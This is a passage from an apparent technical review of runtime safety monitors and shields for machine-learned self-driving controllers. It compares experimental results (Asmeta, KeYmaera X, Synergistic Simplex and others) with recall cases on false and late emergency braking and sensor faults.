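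The one remaining crash happened at a rate of one decision per second. The simulator reports only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so the car in the ego vehicle's lane was missing from the list until the ego vehicle overtook a car in another lane. Bombarda and colleagues doubled the decision rate and had no crashes in 100 runs, including 50 extra ones. This is weak evidence that the higher rate fixed the problem, because if the crash rate were still one in 50 runs, there would be about a 13 per cent chance of seeing no crashes in 100.

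How far the car got varied widely between rules. The average distances below are for the ordinary agent on one lane, deciding once a second.

| Version | Distance in 100 s | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 0.97 km | – |
| Super-safe | 0.08 km | 15% |
| Slower | 0.89 km | 21% |
| Faster | 1.44 km | 40% |

The super-safe car covered only 80 metres, partly because the ordinary agent slows to a stop on an empty road. Early braking let the car ahead drive out of sensor range, and the enforcer does nothing when it detects no car ahead. With the adversarial agent, which always tries to speed up, the car covered 1.34 km under the same rule. The faster version did part of the driving as well as guarding against collisions. It overruled the agent's habit of slowing down, so the car covered more ground than it did unmonitored.

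With the adversarial agent, the slower and faster versions changed exactly 51 per cent of decisions in every run at one decision per second, and exactly 50.5 per cent at two decisions per second. Since this agent always commands more speed, the car probably alternated between braking and accelerating, the chatter described earlier, which crash counts don't show. The enforcer needed only about 30 milliseconds of computing time per decision.

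### The shield based on online model checking

An ordinary model checker explores every state that a system could reach. FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* describes a shield that explores only the states reachable from the current one before the next check, which keeps the search short enough to run while driving. In each cycle, the shield copies the current traffic into its model and checks the agent's actions in order of preference. It rejects an action if it finds a way the action could bring the time to collision with any vehicle below two seconds, and it lets through the first action for which it finds none.

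This interferes less than a monitor that always brakes. If the agent's first choice is to speed up and its second is to hold its speed, the shield may only need to switch to the second.

The two-second rule works well when the car ahead holds a constant speed. If the ego vehicle is closing on that car at speed w, the rule leaves a gap of 2w. With a braking deceleration of b, the ego vehicle needs a gap of w²/(2b) to slow to the other car's speed, so it has enough room if w is no more than 4b. At 5 m/s², that covers closing speeds up to 20 m/s, which is ample on a highway where all traffic moves in the same direction. But like any limit on time to collision, the rule sets no minimum gap at equal speeds, so it gives little protection if the car ahead brakes hard.

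FOMAAD tested the shield on one-lane and three-lane roads with several agents, and reports that it prevented collisions with little loss of distance travelled. This supports the claim that the method works in the case study, but the result can't be compared with the Asmeta enforcer's 1 crash in 800 because the account doesn't include the number of runs or collisions.

### The KeYmaera X proof and its monitor

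*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) starts with a proof about how the cars move. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine a program's separate decisions with continuous motion. The model has an ego vehicle and one other car in the same lane. The ego vehicle's controller runs at least once every T seconds, and the other car may accelerate or brake at any moment within its physical limits. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer proved that if the ego vehicle starts with enough room to stop and obeys a certain condition at each decision, the two cars never collide, however long the trip.

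They then used a tool called ModelPlex to turn the proved model into a formula that a computer can check against a network's inputs and outputs. When the ego vehicle is behind, the formula always allows braking. It allows speeding up only if the gap exceeds a threshold equal to the RSS distance, with T as the response time. It allows holding speed under the same condition, with the acceleration set to zero.

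In the earlier RSS example, with the ego vehicle at 20 m/s behind a car at 15 m/s, speeding up needs a gap of 34.8 metres, holding speed needs 29.3, and braking immediately needs 19.3. Between 19.3 and 34.8 metres the state is critical in the sense used here, because the controller could make it unrecoverable by speeding up. The monitor only has to forbid speeding up in some of these states, for example at 32 metres, and does not have to brake.

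Prebet and colleagues tried two ways of using the formula. Their monitor replaces a forbidden action with braking, and their shield picks the allowed action that the network ranks highest. At 32 metres, if the network ranks speeding up first and holding speed second, the monitor brakes and the shield holds the current speed.

### Differences between the specification and the simulator

The proof covers the written specification, and Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator departs from it in several ways.

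The most basic difference is that braking slows any moving car in the specification, but not always in the simulator. There, the supplied agents' actions raise or lower a target speed in steps of 5 m/s, and a separate routine adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is doing 10 m/s with a target of 20, the "brake" action lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up. A monitor whose proof assumes that braking reduces speed therefore gives no guarantee for these agents. Prebet and colleagues changed the setting so that actions control acceleration directly, and trained new networks.

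The other cars also drive too gently. They follow the Intelligent Driver Model, developed to study congestion, and rarely brake hard, although the specification allows them to. The specification also allows for the ego vehicle braking at less than full force, but the simulator always applies full force. The starting positions appear to cover only a small part of the range the specification permits, and some simulated speeds fall outside its limits. Prebet and colleagues had to loosen one of the shield's checks to allow for these speeds, because the shield would otherwise have switched itself off.

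The simulator moves the cars in short time steps, whereas the proof treats their motion as continuous. A few simulated cars crashed even though they braked as the proof requires, but these crashes disappeared when Prebet and colleagues shortened the steps.

The first two differences also affect the Asmeta results, since Bombarda and colleagues used the supplied agents and traffic. Their enforcer's "slow down" command may not have slowed the car at once, and their tests probably contained few cars that braked hard. The enforcer prevented nearly all crashes in that traffic, but this does not show that it would cope with a car ahead making an emergency stop.

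### Crash-free runs by an unsafe network

Prebet and colleagues ran the new network 1,000 times in the simulator's normal traffic and 1,000 times behind a car making an emergency stop, with the ego vehicle's brakes at their guaranteed minimum. All runs started from states in which braking could still prevent a collision. The crash rates and average rewards were as follows.

| Controller | Normal traffic: crashes | Normal traffic: reward | Braking car ahead: crashes | Braking car ahead: reward |
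|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0% | 17.63 | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| With monitor | 0% | 16.72 | 0% | 16.47 |
| With shield | 0% | 17.63 | 0% | 16.47 |

In normal traffic, there were no crashes for either safeguard to prevent. The monitor reduced the reward by about 5 per cent there, and the shield did not reduce it. Behind a braking car, each safeguard prevented a crash in nearly every run. How safe the network appears and how much monitoring helps therefore both depend on how the car ahead drives.

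Prebet and colleagues also searched mathematically for inputs on which the network would choose a forbidden action. The search found 14,917 regions of such inputs in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions, where none of the 1,000 ordinary runs had started, produced 538 crashes even in normal traffic. Braking would have prevented all of them.

They then trained a smaller network on traffic in which cars often made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind braking cars. The search still found 11,059 dangerous regions, and simulations started from them produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind braking cars. These counts are not crash rates, because the search targets bad cases. But they show that 1,000 successful runs can leave thousands of failures undiscovered, which is a good reason to keep the monitor on after better training.

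### Two earlier designs

Simplex-Drive, an earlier application of the Simplex architecture to driving from 2021, switches between a controller trained by reinforcement learning and a backup based on velocity obstacles. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities at which the ego vehicle would hit another vehicle if that vehicle kept its present speed and direction. If a car 20 metres ahead is doing 15 m/s, the set for the next five seconds includes every straight-ahead speed above 19 m/s. The backup chooses velocities outside these sets, so it can keep the car moving by slowing down or steering round traffic. However, its prediction of another vehicle's path is wrong if that vehicle brakes or turns.

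*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) tested a shield on 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a database of motion-planning problems for self-driving cars. The shield uses reachable sets to find a safe action when the agent's choice is unsafe. The agent had trained without the shield. Adding it reduced collisions from 10 to 0 and increased the number of scenarios in which the car reached its goal from 1,907 to 1,925. In one scenario, the unshielded agent changed lane too early and hit a truck, while the shielded agent changed lane just in time and reached its goal.

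The shield took 43 milliseconds on average. Its test is valuable because the agent was already fairly good, colliding in only one scenario in 200, so a safeguard could easily have prevented more trips from finishing than it saved. This shield did not, but it prevented only ten collisions, so the test provides little evidence about rarer kinds.

### Synergistic Simplex and the hidden obstacle

A learned controller in the ABZ tests could choose a bad action, but the monitor always received correct positions for the vehicles it observed. *Synergistic Simplex* deals with a learned layer that fails to detect an obstacle. Its safety layer has a separate detector that groups lidar measurements by their geometry. The detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings.

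This also sets a top speed. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the detector is certain to find a half-metre obstacle within 30 metres. The lidar in the tests took two measurements a second, so the car can travel for up to 0.5 seconds before the next one. If its brakes take another 0.2 seconds to take effect and then slow it at 8 m/s², it can stop within 30 metres from about 17 m/s, and the guarantee does not hold above that speed.

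The main tests ran in the CARLA simulator and used TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model, as the learned layer. The researchers recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car drove as if the obstacle were not there. The weather was clear and there was no other traffic. The researchers compared the learned layer alone, an earlier design called Perception Simplex that can only brake, and the new design, with ten runs of each in two scenarios.

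| Design | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Obstacle in lane: routes finished | Obstacle beside lane: collisions | Obstacle beside lane: routes finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Braking only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Braking or throttle release | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With the obstacle in the car's lane, both safety layers stopped the car every time. The braking-only design had no lane information, so it usually also stopped for the obstacle in the next lane, which was no threat. The new design takes the lane boundaries from the learned layer. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away. It finished the route in seven of ten runs, taking 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 seconds for the learned layer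 alone. In the other three runs, it braked because the obstacle appeared to extend slightly into the car's lane.

Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on the component it checks. *Synergistic Simplex* argues that lane information is an acceptable exception if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. Failing to detect an obstacle then does not affect the lane boundaries, and a car that misreads its lane is in danger with or without the monitor.

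The argument is sound if only obstacle detection fails, but the protection weakens if lane detection fails at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lane error causes a system failure 20 per cent of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one 90 per cent of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer 50 per cent of the time. When both detectors fail, the paper's formulas give a failure probability of 92 per cent for the learned layer alone, 20 per cent with braking only and 56 per cent with the new design. The two detectors also share sensor inputs, so one bad input could disrupt both.

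The new design can also send the obstacle's position back to the learned layer and request a new plan. TransFuser++ cannot accept these requests, so the researchers tested this feature with another planner in nuPlan, a planning simulator. The car finished 29 of the 39 routes that had an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car was close enough to the obstacle for the safety layer to brake.

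### A supervisor whose switch never acted

A supervisor can change the results of a test without switching controllers. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the written instructions given to LMDrive, a driving model that also takes camera images and lidar data. These instructions are normally separate fragments such as "turn left" and "watch out for pedestrians". The researchers rewrote them as connected sentences with distances and speeds, for example an instruction to turn left but first yield to a pedestrian 5 metres away.

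They also added a supervisor modelled on Simplex. It was to hand control to CARLA's own rule-based driver for at least a second if either of two rules failed:

- Before a junction, the predicted path must bend by more than 20 degrees in the direction of the instructed turn.
- If the model applies the throttle, the car must start moving within about 1.5 seconds.

The supervisor also limited steering to 80 per cent of its range and throttle to 90 per cent at every step, whether or not a rule had failed.

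The tests covered 16 routes in eight simulated towns, with five repetitions. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The table gives average scores for the original model and a version that Li and colleagues trained further on ranked driving actions.

| Model and instructions | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
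| Original, usual fragments | 32.5 | 34.1 |
| Retrained, usual fragments | 32.5 | 33.2 |
| Retrained, connected sentences | 40.5 | 35.7 |

Li and colleagues logged 96 runs of the retrained model with the supervisor on, half with each kind of instruction. Neither rule failed, so the supervisor never switched controllers, and any effect came from the limits on steering and throttle. The two gains are small enough to be due to chance. The loss in the last row is larger, although the confidence intervals still overlap slightly. Li and colleagues attribute it to the fuller instructions, which they say led the model to steer more sharply round hazards until the limit cut the manoeuvre short. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the limit.

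The switch to the rule-based driver never activated, so the scores do not measure its effect. This could mean that no car took a wrong turn or got stuck, or that the rules missed the cases that occurred. The cars completed less than half of their routes on average in most configurations, so much went wrong, but none of it triggered the supervisor. The runs also do not show whether the rule-based driver could have taken over safely.

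A test of the switch would need runs in which it should act. The researchers could replay a right turn when the instruction is to turn left, as the *Synergistic Simplex* experiment replays the commands for an empty road. They could then count how often the rules detect the error, how often the backup recovers, and how often the supervisor takes over needlessly. Runs with only the steering and throttle limits would separate the effect of those limits from that of the switch.

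Li and colleagues also tested a monitor that intervened, making an emergency stop whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds. The retrained model's score dropped from 32.5 to 22.0 because the car kept stopping for false alarms and starting again until the run timed out for lack of progress. The online model-checking shield uses the same two-second limit, apparently with little loss of performance. This could be because the shield looks for another acceptable action before braking, and because it operates on a highway with no crossing traffic.

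### Which results are comparable

The table summarizes the main results. "Runs" means runs per condition, except in the Asmeta tests, where the adversarial agents had more runs with the enforcer than without it.

| Study and test | Runs | Collisions without monitor | Collisions with monitor | Effect on driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombarda and colleagues, ordinary agent, three lanes | 100 | 10% | 0% | Average distance rose from 1.97 to 2.02 km |
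| Bombarda and colleagues, adversarial agents, both roads | 200 without, 400 with | 100% | 0.25% | Longer drives, because crashes had cut the others short |
| FOMAAD, one and three lanes | No count | No count | Prevented, no count | Minor loss of efficiency |
| Prebet and colleagues, normal traffic | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | Reward fell 5% with the monitor and was unchanged with the shield |
| Prebet and colleagues, braking car ahead | 1,000 | 99.6% | 0% | Reward tripled |
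| *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* | 2,000 | 0.5% | 0% | Goals reached rose from 95.4% to 96.3% |
| *Synergistic Simplex*, obstacle in lane | 10 | 100% | 0% | No routes finished either way |
| *Synergistic Simplex*, obstacle beside lane | 10 | 0% | 0% | Routes finished fell from 10 to 1 with braking only, or to 7 with throttle release |
| Li and colleagues, supervisor that never switched | 80 | Part of score | Part of score | Score changed by +1.6, +0.7 and −4.7 |
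| Li and colleagues, two-second braking rule | 80 | Part of score | Part of score | Score fell by 10.5 |

The collision figures with and without a monitor are comparable within a row because the experimenters kept the controller and the kind of traffic the same. Some comparisons between monitors in the same study are fair for the same reason, including those among the three Asmeta versions on one lane, between the KeYmaera X monitor and shield, and between braking with and without throttle release.

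Comparisons down the columns are much less reliable because the reduction in collisions depends mainly on how badly the unmonitored controller drove. Several monitors prevented every collision, but one was tested on an agent that crashed once in 200 scenarios without it, and another on a replayed command that was certain to cause a crash. The same caution applies to the learned monitors and black-ice filters described earlier, because their designers chose dangerous test scenes.

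Results of zero collisions also differ in strength as evidence, because the number of runs varies. If a monitor has no collisions in 10 runs, its true collision rate in that test could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The limit falls to about 3 per cent after 100 runs, 0.3 per cent after 1,000 and 0.15 per cent after 2,000. All these limits apply only to scenarios drawn in the same way, and the search by Prebet and colleagues shows how much such a draw can miss.

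The results for the three monitors are not directly comparable, even though they share a case study. The Asmeta enforcer and the online model-checking shield are the easiest to compare, since both teams used the same simulator and highway task. If their agents, run lengths and decision rates also matched, collision counts would show which did better. Prebet and colleagues changed the actions, trained their own networks, reduced the traffic density and screened the starting states, so recording no collisions in 1,000 runs does not show that their monitor outperforms the Asmeta enforcer. Their proof is stronger, however, because it covers collisions and not just the choice of action.

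The *Synergistic Simplex* results should be considered separately from the highway-env results. The safety layer had to detect the obstacle itself, which no monitor in the highway-env tests had to do, but the obstacle never moved. A monitor could do well in one kind of test and fail the other.

The measures of lost driving performance are not interchangeable either. A highway-env reward cannot be converted into a CARLA driving score, and finishing a ten-second route is not comparable to driving a kilometre of highway. Only the direction of an effect can be compared across studies. In the fair comparisons, the milder response kept the car moving better without adding collisions. The KeYmaera X shield kept the reward that its monitor lost in normal traffic, releasing the throttle led to more finished routes than braking alone, and the current-speed RSS rule allowed more driving than the worst-case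 rule. The steering limit in LMDrive was also mild, but it applied all the time, including when the car needed to steer sharply to avoid something.

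## How a monitor can miss a collision or cause one

Most of the monitors tested above received exact positions and braked on roads whose grip their designers knew. On a real road, the argument that a monitor keeps the vehicle safe rests on four premises:

1. The monitor's measurements match the true state closely enough.
2. Other road users stay within the limits that the monitor's model assumes.
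3. The intervention changes the vehicle's motion as calculated and does no harm of its own.
4. The monitor acts while the intervention can still succeed.

If all four premises hold, the learned controller cannot cause a collision of the kind the monitor guards against, no matter how badly it drives. Crashes on public roads and vehicle recalls show how each can fail.

### Blind spots shared with the controller

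A monitor that relies on the controller's perception system misses the same objects as the controller, so it calculates that the road is clear just when the controller fails to slow down, as in the earlier example of the overlooked cyclist. In the RiskMonitor tests, the monitor caught fewer than a fifth of the collisions with objects that the planner had not detected.

Separate sensors do not help if the fault lies in the data they share. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the vehicle combines it, and calibration faults that misplace everything a sensor detects while the sensor appears to work normally. If the data freezes for half a second as a car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s, the monitor overestimates the gap by 10 metres. A sensor that points one degree off misplaces an object 100 metres ahead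 by 1.7 metres, about half a lane.

A fault of this kind led the truck maker Paccar to recall more than 6,000 trucks in late 2026. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the radar software failed to save its settings and went back to a default mounting position. The trucks could then brake for stationary or slow objects in the lane to their left.

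Some conditions hide a hazard from the vehicle. In June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke, then braked hard while trying to steer away, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

### What independent sensing buys and costs

The usual remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors and software. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) contrasts two designs. One combines camera, radar and lidar into a single picture of the road and may fail when mud covers the camera. The other has two channels, such as one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the car alone.

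The benefit of a second channel depends on how often both channels fail together. If each misses one obstacle in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. But suppose one in a hundred of the first channel's misses has a cause that makes the second miss the obstacle too. Both then miss about one obstacle in a million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for this with a factor c, requiring only that the probability of a joint error be at most c times the product of the separate probabilities. In this example, c is about 100.

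They argue that c can be small even for sensors that fail in the same weather. In heavy rain or snow, for example, a camera may miss an object, while lidar may detect a "ghost" where particles reflect its light. However, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested neural networks, which interpret the sensor data in such systems, on three-dimensional digits seen from different directions. It found that independent errors cannot be taken for granted even when the networks receive different data. This is weak evidence about cameras and lidar, which differ much more than two views of a digit, but it is a reason to measure c instead of assuming it.

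Using a different method can matter as much as using a different sensor. Ferreira and colleagues note that a backup sensor can help when hardware fails, but not when a familiar object appears in a form unfamiliar to the network, such as an overturned truck. A monitor that only measures the distance to solid objects does not need to recognise the truck, but it also cannot tell a pedestrian from a vehicle.

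Two channels can also disagree. If the monitor brakes when either one detects an obstacle, it has the false alarms of both, but if it waits for both to agree, it misses any obstacle that either one misses. Sensors may even interfere with each other. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking was off. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, this was because the Volvo system's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors.

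### Drivers who exceed the model's limits

The earlier RSS example required a gap of 34.8 metres between an ego vehicle at 20 m/s and a car ahead at 15 m/s, assuming that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead, and the ego vehicle accelerates throughout its half-second response time as the formula assumes, the ego vehicle hits it at 5.8 m/s. If the ego vehicle only holds its speed during that time, it stops nearly 3 metres short, so a cautious assumption about the ego vehicle's acceleration can make up for a modest error about the other car's braking.

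It cannot always prevent a collision after a close cut-in. Suppose a car at 15 m/s moves in 20 metres ahead of the same ego vehicle, which holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the other car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by less than 5 metres before the ego vehicle matches that speed. If the other car brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it enters the lane, the ego vehicle hits it at 10.5 m/s, even though it responds as the rule requires.

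As with the earlier cut-in, the best response is to track the other car's sideways movement and react before it enters the lane. If the ego vehicle brakes gently at 3 m/s² for the second before the cut-in, it slows to 17 m/s with a gap of 21.5 metres, and it stops 3 metres short of the braking car. But reacting this early means also slowing down for many drivers who drift towards the line and never cross it.

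A model can also fail by predicting only one future when several are possible. In April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) says the fault arises when another car edges out of a driveway and then stops. Above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane, base its plan on that prediction, and be unable to respond in time. A reachable set would have included both stopping and continuing. The report attributes the fault to the driving software and does not mention Zoox's separate collision-checking layer.

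*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) warns of the opposite error, in which a shield intervenes unnecessarily because its model is inaccurate. It proposes shields that adapt over time. Such adaptation could fit a monitor to local traffic, but engineers would have to show that the boundary remains safe as it moves.

### Brakes on a wet road

Suppose the monitor assumes braking of 8 m/s², but the road is wet and allows only 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the monitor triggers the brakes 29 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the car covers 4 metres before they take effect. It then has 25 metres in which to stop and needs 40, so it hits the obstacle at 12.2 m/s. In general, a car that triggers its brakes exactly at the calculated boundary hits the obstacle at

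v·√(1 − b/b̂),

where v is its speed, b̂ is the braking that the monitor assumed and b is the braking the road allows. Here the result is 61 per cent of the original speed, whether the car was doing 20 m/s or 40.

Designers could assume a wet road all year, which would move the boundary at 20 m/s out to 44 metres. On a dry road, the monitor would then brake three-quarters of a second before it had to, and many controllers would have started to brake by themselves in that time. The car could instead estimate the grip while driving, but in the black-ice tests described earlier, it had no information about the ice until it got there.

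### Needless emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary vehicles is a runtime monitor for human drivers, and it can cause a collision by braking too readily. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States because their camera software could brake earlier than drivers expected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) gives the cause as software "conservatively tuned" to detect coming frontal crashes. In four of the 376 reports Hyundai had received, a vehicle following closely hit the braking car from behind. Hyundai's investigators began work in January 2025 and first reproduced the fault in June, which suggests that ordinary testing could easily miss it.

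Two other investigations concern vehicles that braked with no apparent obstacle ahead. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Freightliner and Western Star trucks, and its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) covers the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas. Some Atlas owners said dealers had told them the braking was normal.

A fourth case, in NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), involves Tesla's adaptive cruise control, which is separate from its emergency braking. The table compares all four cases. Its last two columns are calculated from the other columns.

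| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reports of a crash | Reports per 10,000 vehicles | Share with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | 9 | 1% |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | About 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 14 | 7% |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | 19 | 0.5% |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 373 | 0% |

The table does not give true rates of false braking, because many of the complaints are unconfirmed and owners do not report every incident. It does show that frequent false braking need not cause many crashes, though one of the truck reports involved a death. The Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and their drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless car has nobody to do that.

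Self-driving software has contributed to the same kind of crash by braking hard. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA concluded that Zoox's vehicles had done this in four collisions, three of which injured somebody. According to Zoox (2025), one vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it as a motorcycle tried to overtake. Four days later, another wrongly predicted a collision as a motorcycle moving between lanes approached quickly from behind. Zoox considered the risk low but recalled the software, which it had already updated.

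A monitor does less harm if it releases the brakes as soon as new measurements fail to confirm the obstacle. Daimler, which makes the trucks, told NHTSA that most of the false activations were very brief and cut the speed by 5 mph. If the vehicle ahead slows by that much, a driver 25 metres behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react gets only about 3 metres closer. In the earlier example of full braking to a stop from 20 m/s, the same driver hit the ego vehicle at 12.6 m/s. But releasing the brakes quickly is dangerous when the obstacle is real and the sensors detect it only intermittently.

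Regulators are still weighing the two kinds of error. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed a two-year delay to a standard that requires emergency braking to work at up to 90 mph. Major car makers would have until September 2031 to comply. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that current systems struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light, and also asks for data on false braking.

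### Acting too late

The Tempe crash shows how a system can detect a pedestrian in good time and still not brake. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the accident report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. IEEE Spectrum explains that each time the classification changed, the system treated her as a new object and lost the record of her earlier movement.

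About 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's system determined that a collision was imminent. By then it could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits, and its design ruled out emergency braking only to reduce the severity of a collision. A feature called "action suppression", meant to prevent needless extreme manoeuvres, also held back a response. The design relied on the operator to take over, but the operator was looking down and had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (17.4 m/s) and killed her.

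Braking at that point could still have made the impact much slower. As a rough estimate, if the car was travelling at a steady 39 mph (17 m/s) with 1.2 seconds left, braking at 8 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, as in the earlier examples, would have cut the impact speed to about 5 m/s. This supports the earlier point that a monitor should brake even in an unrecoverable state. Keeping an object's past positions when its class changes would have addressed the earlier error, because a monitor can calculate that something is moving into the car's path without knowing what it is.

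### Checking the premises during the drive

Engineers can also have the vehicle estimate whether the assumptions behind its safety proof still hold. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) proposes listing every such assumption and giving each a monitor that outputs the probability that it is true. The paper's example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. A strong current would violate the assumption about how the vehicle responds to commands, and murky water would violate the one about its sonar.

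The vehicle then combines these probabilities according to which assumptions matter at the time. If it has detected no obstacle, it must account for the chance that it missed one, but not for errors in its distance measurements. It cannot simply multiply the probabilities, because one blurred sonar image can cause both a missed obstacle and a wrong distance.

For a car, a drop in confidence about grip or visibility would be a reason to slow down before any obstacle appears. The proposal is a position paper without test results. It acknowledges that the vehicle can check its measurements only through its own sensors, so a fault that leaves every sensor appearing to work could also mislead this check.

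### A better controller with a less effective monitor

The controller also affects how often a vehicle meets situations its monitor cannot handle. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether further training of a controller could make an unchanged monitor less effective.

The controller was a single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that drove a car in CARLA at up to 50 km/h. Five successive versions of it were saved, C1 to C5. The monitor had its own lidar and used no machine learning. It compared two successive measurements to estimate how fast the car was approaching an obstacle, and triggered emergency braking when the car came within braking distance of it.

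Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. It first drove them without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded drive with the monitor, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard. Coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented. The table gives the results in the lightest traffic, with 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles on the map.

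| Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Without the monitor, C5 crashed 42 per cent less often than C2, but with the monitor on, it crashed slightly more often. The difference was larger in heavier traffic, as the next table shows.

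| Traffic | Without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | With monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the monitored car crashed 18 per cent more often with controller C5 than with C2, although without the monitor C5 was 26 per cent safer than C2. The monitor still prevented more than half of the crashes for every controller at every traffic level.

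The evidence that coverage fell is stronger than the evidence that the vehicle became less safe. Between C2 and C5, coverage fell by 14 to 19 percentage points in all four kinds of traffic. Crashes rose by only 4 per cent in the lightest traffic, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Training as a whole made the monitored car safer. It was less safe with C5 than with C2, but safer with C5 than with C1 or C4 at every traffic level.

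Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common. They trained one controller once, and even C5 crashed about every 3.4 kilometres when it drove alone. The monitor also could not cause crashes in this set-up, because its false alarms could not brake the car. It raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 per cent of simulation steps, or 24 to 60 steps in ten minutes of driving. Some were probably early warnings of real danger, because every alert more than two seconds before a crash counted as false. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply by late 2026.

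### How coverage falls

A monitor can deal with some of a controller's hazards more easily than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it prevents 90 per cent of crashes into slow vehicles ahead and 20 per cent of crashes with people who step out from the side. The table shows one controller before training and two possible results of training it, per 100,000 kilometres.

| | Before training | Fewer easy hazards | Fewer easy, more hard hazards |
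|---|---|---|---|
| Easy hazards (90% prevented) | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Hard hazards (20% prevented) | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Crashes without monitor | 100 | 30 | 40 |
| Crashes prevented | 76 | 13 | 15 |
| Coverage | 76% | 43% | 38% |
| Crashes with monitor | 24 | 17 | 25 |

In the middle column, training removed only hazards that the monitor usually handled. Coverage fell sharply, but the vehicle became safer. In the last column, the controller also got into more hard situations, perhaps because it had learned to drive faster. It crashed far less often on its own than before training, but the monitored vehicle crashed slightly more often.

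If hazards of type i occur at rate h_i and the monitor prevents a share c_i of them, the vehicle's crash rate is the sum of h_i(1 − c_i) over all types. If the shares stay the same, the crash rate can rise only if some type of hazard becomes more frequent. Terrosi and colleagues did not break the crashes down by type, so their results do not show which hazards became more common or harder to prevent.

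They also describe a second way a collision could happen, which their experiment excluded. A controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely if left alone, but that trigger the monitor's emergency braking, causing another vehicle to hit the car from behind.

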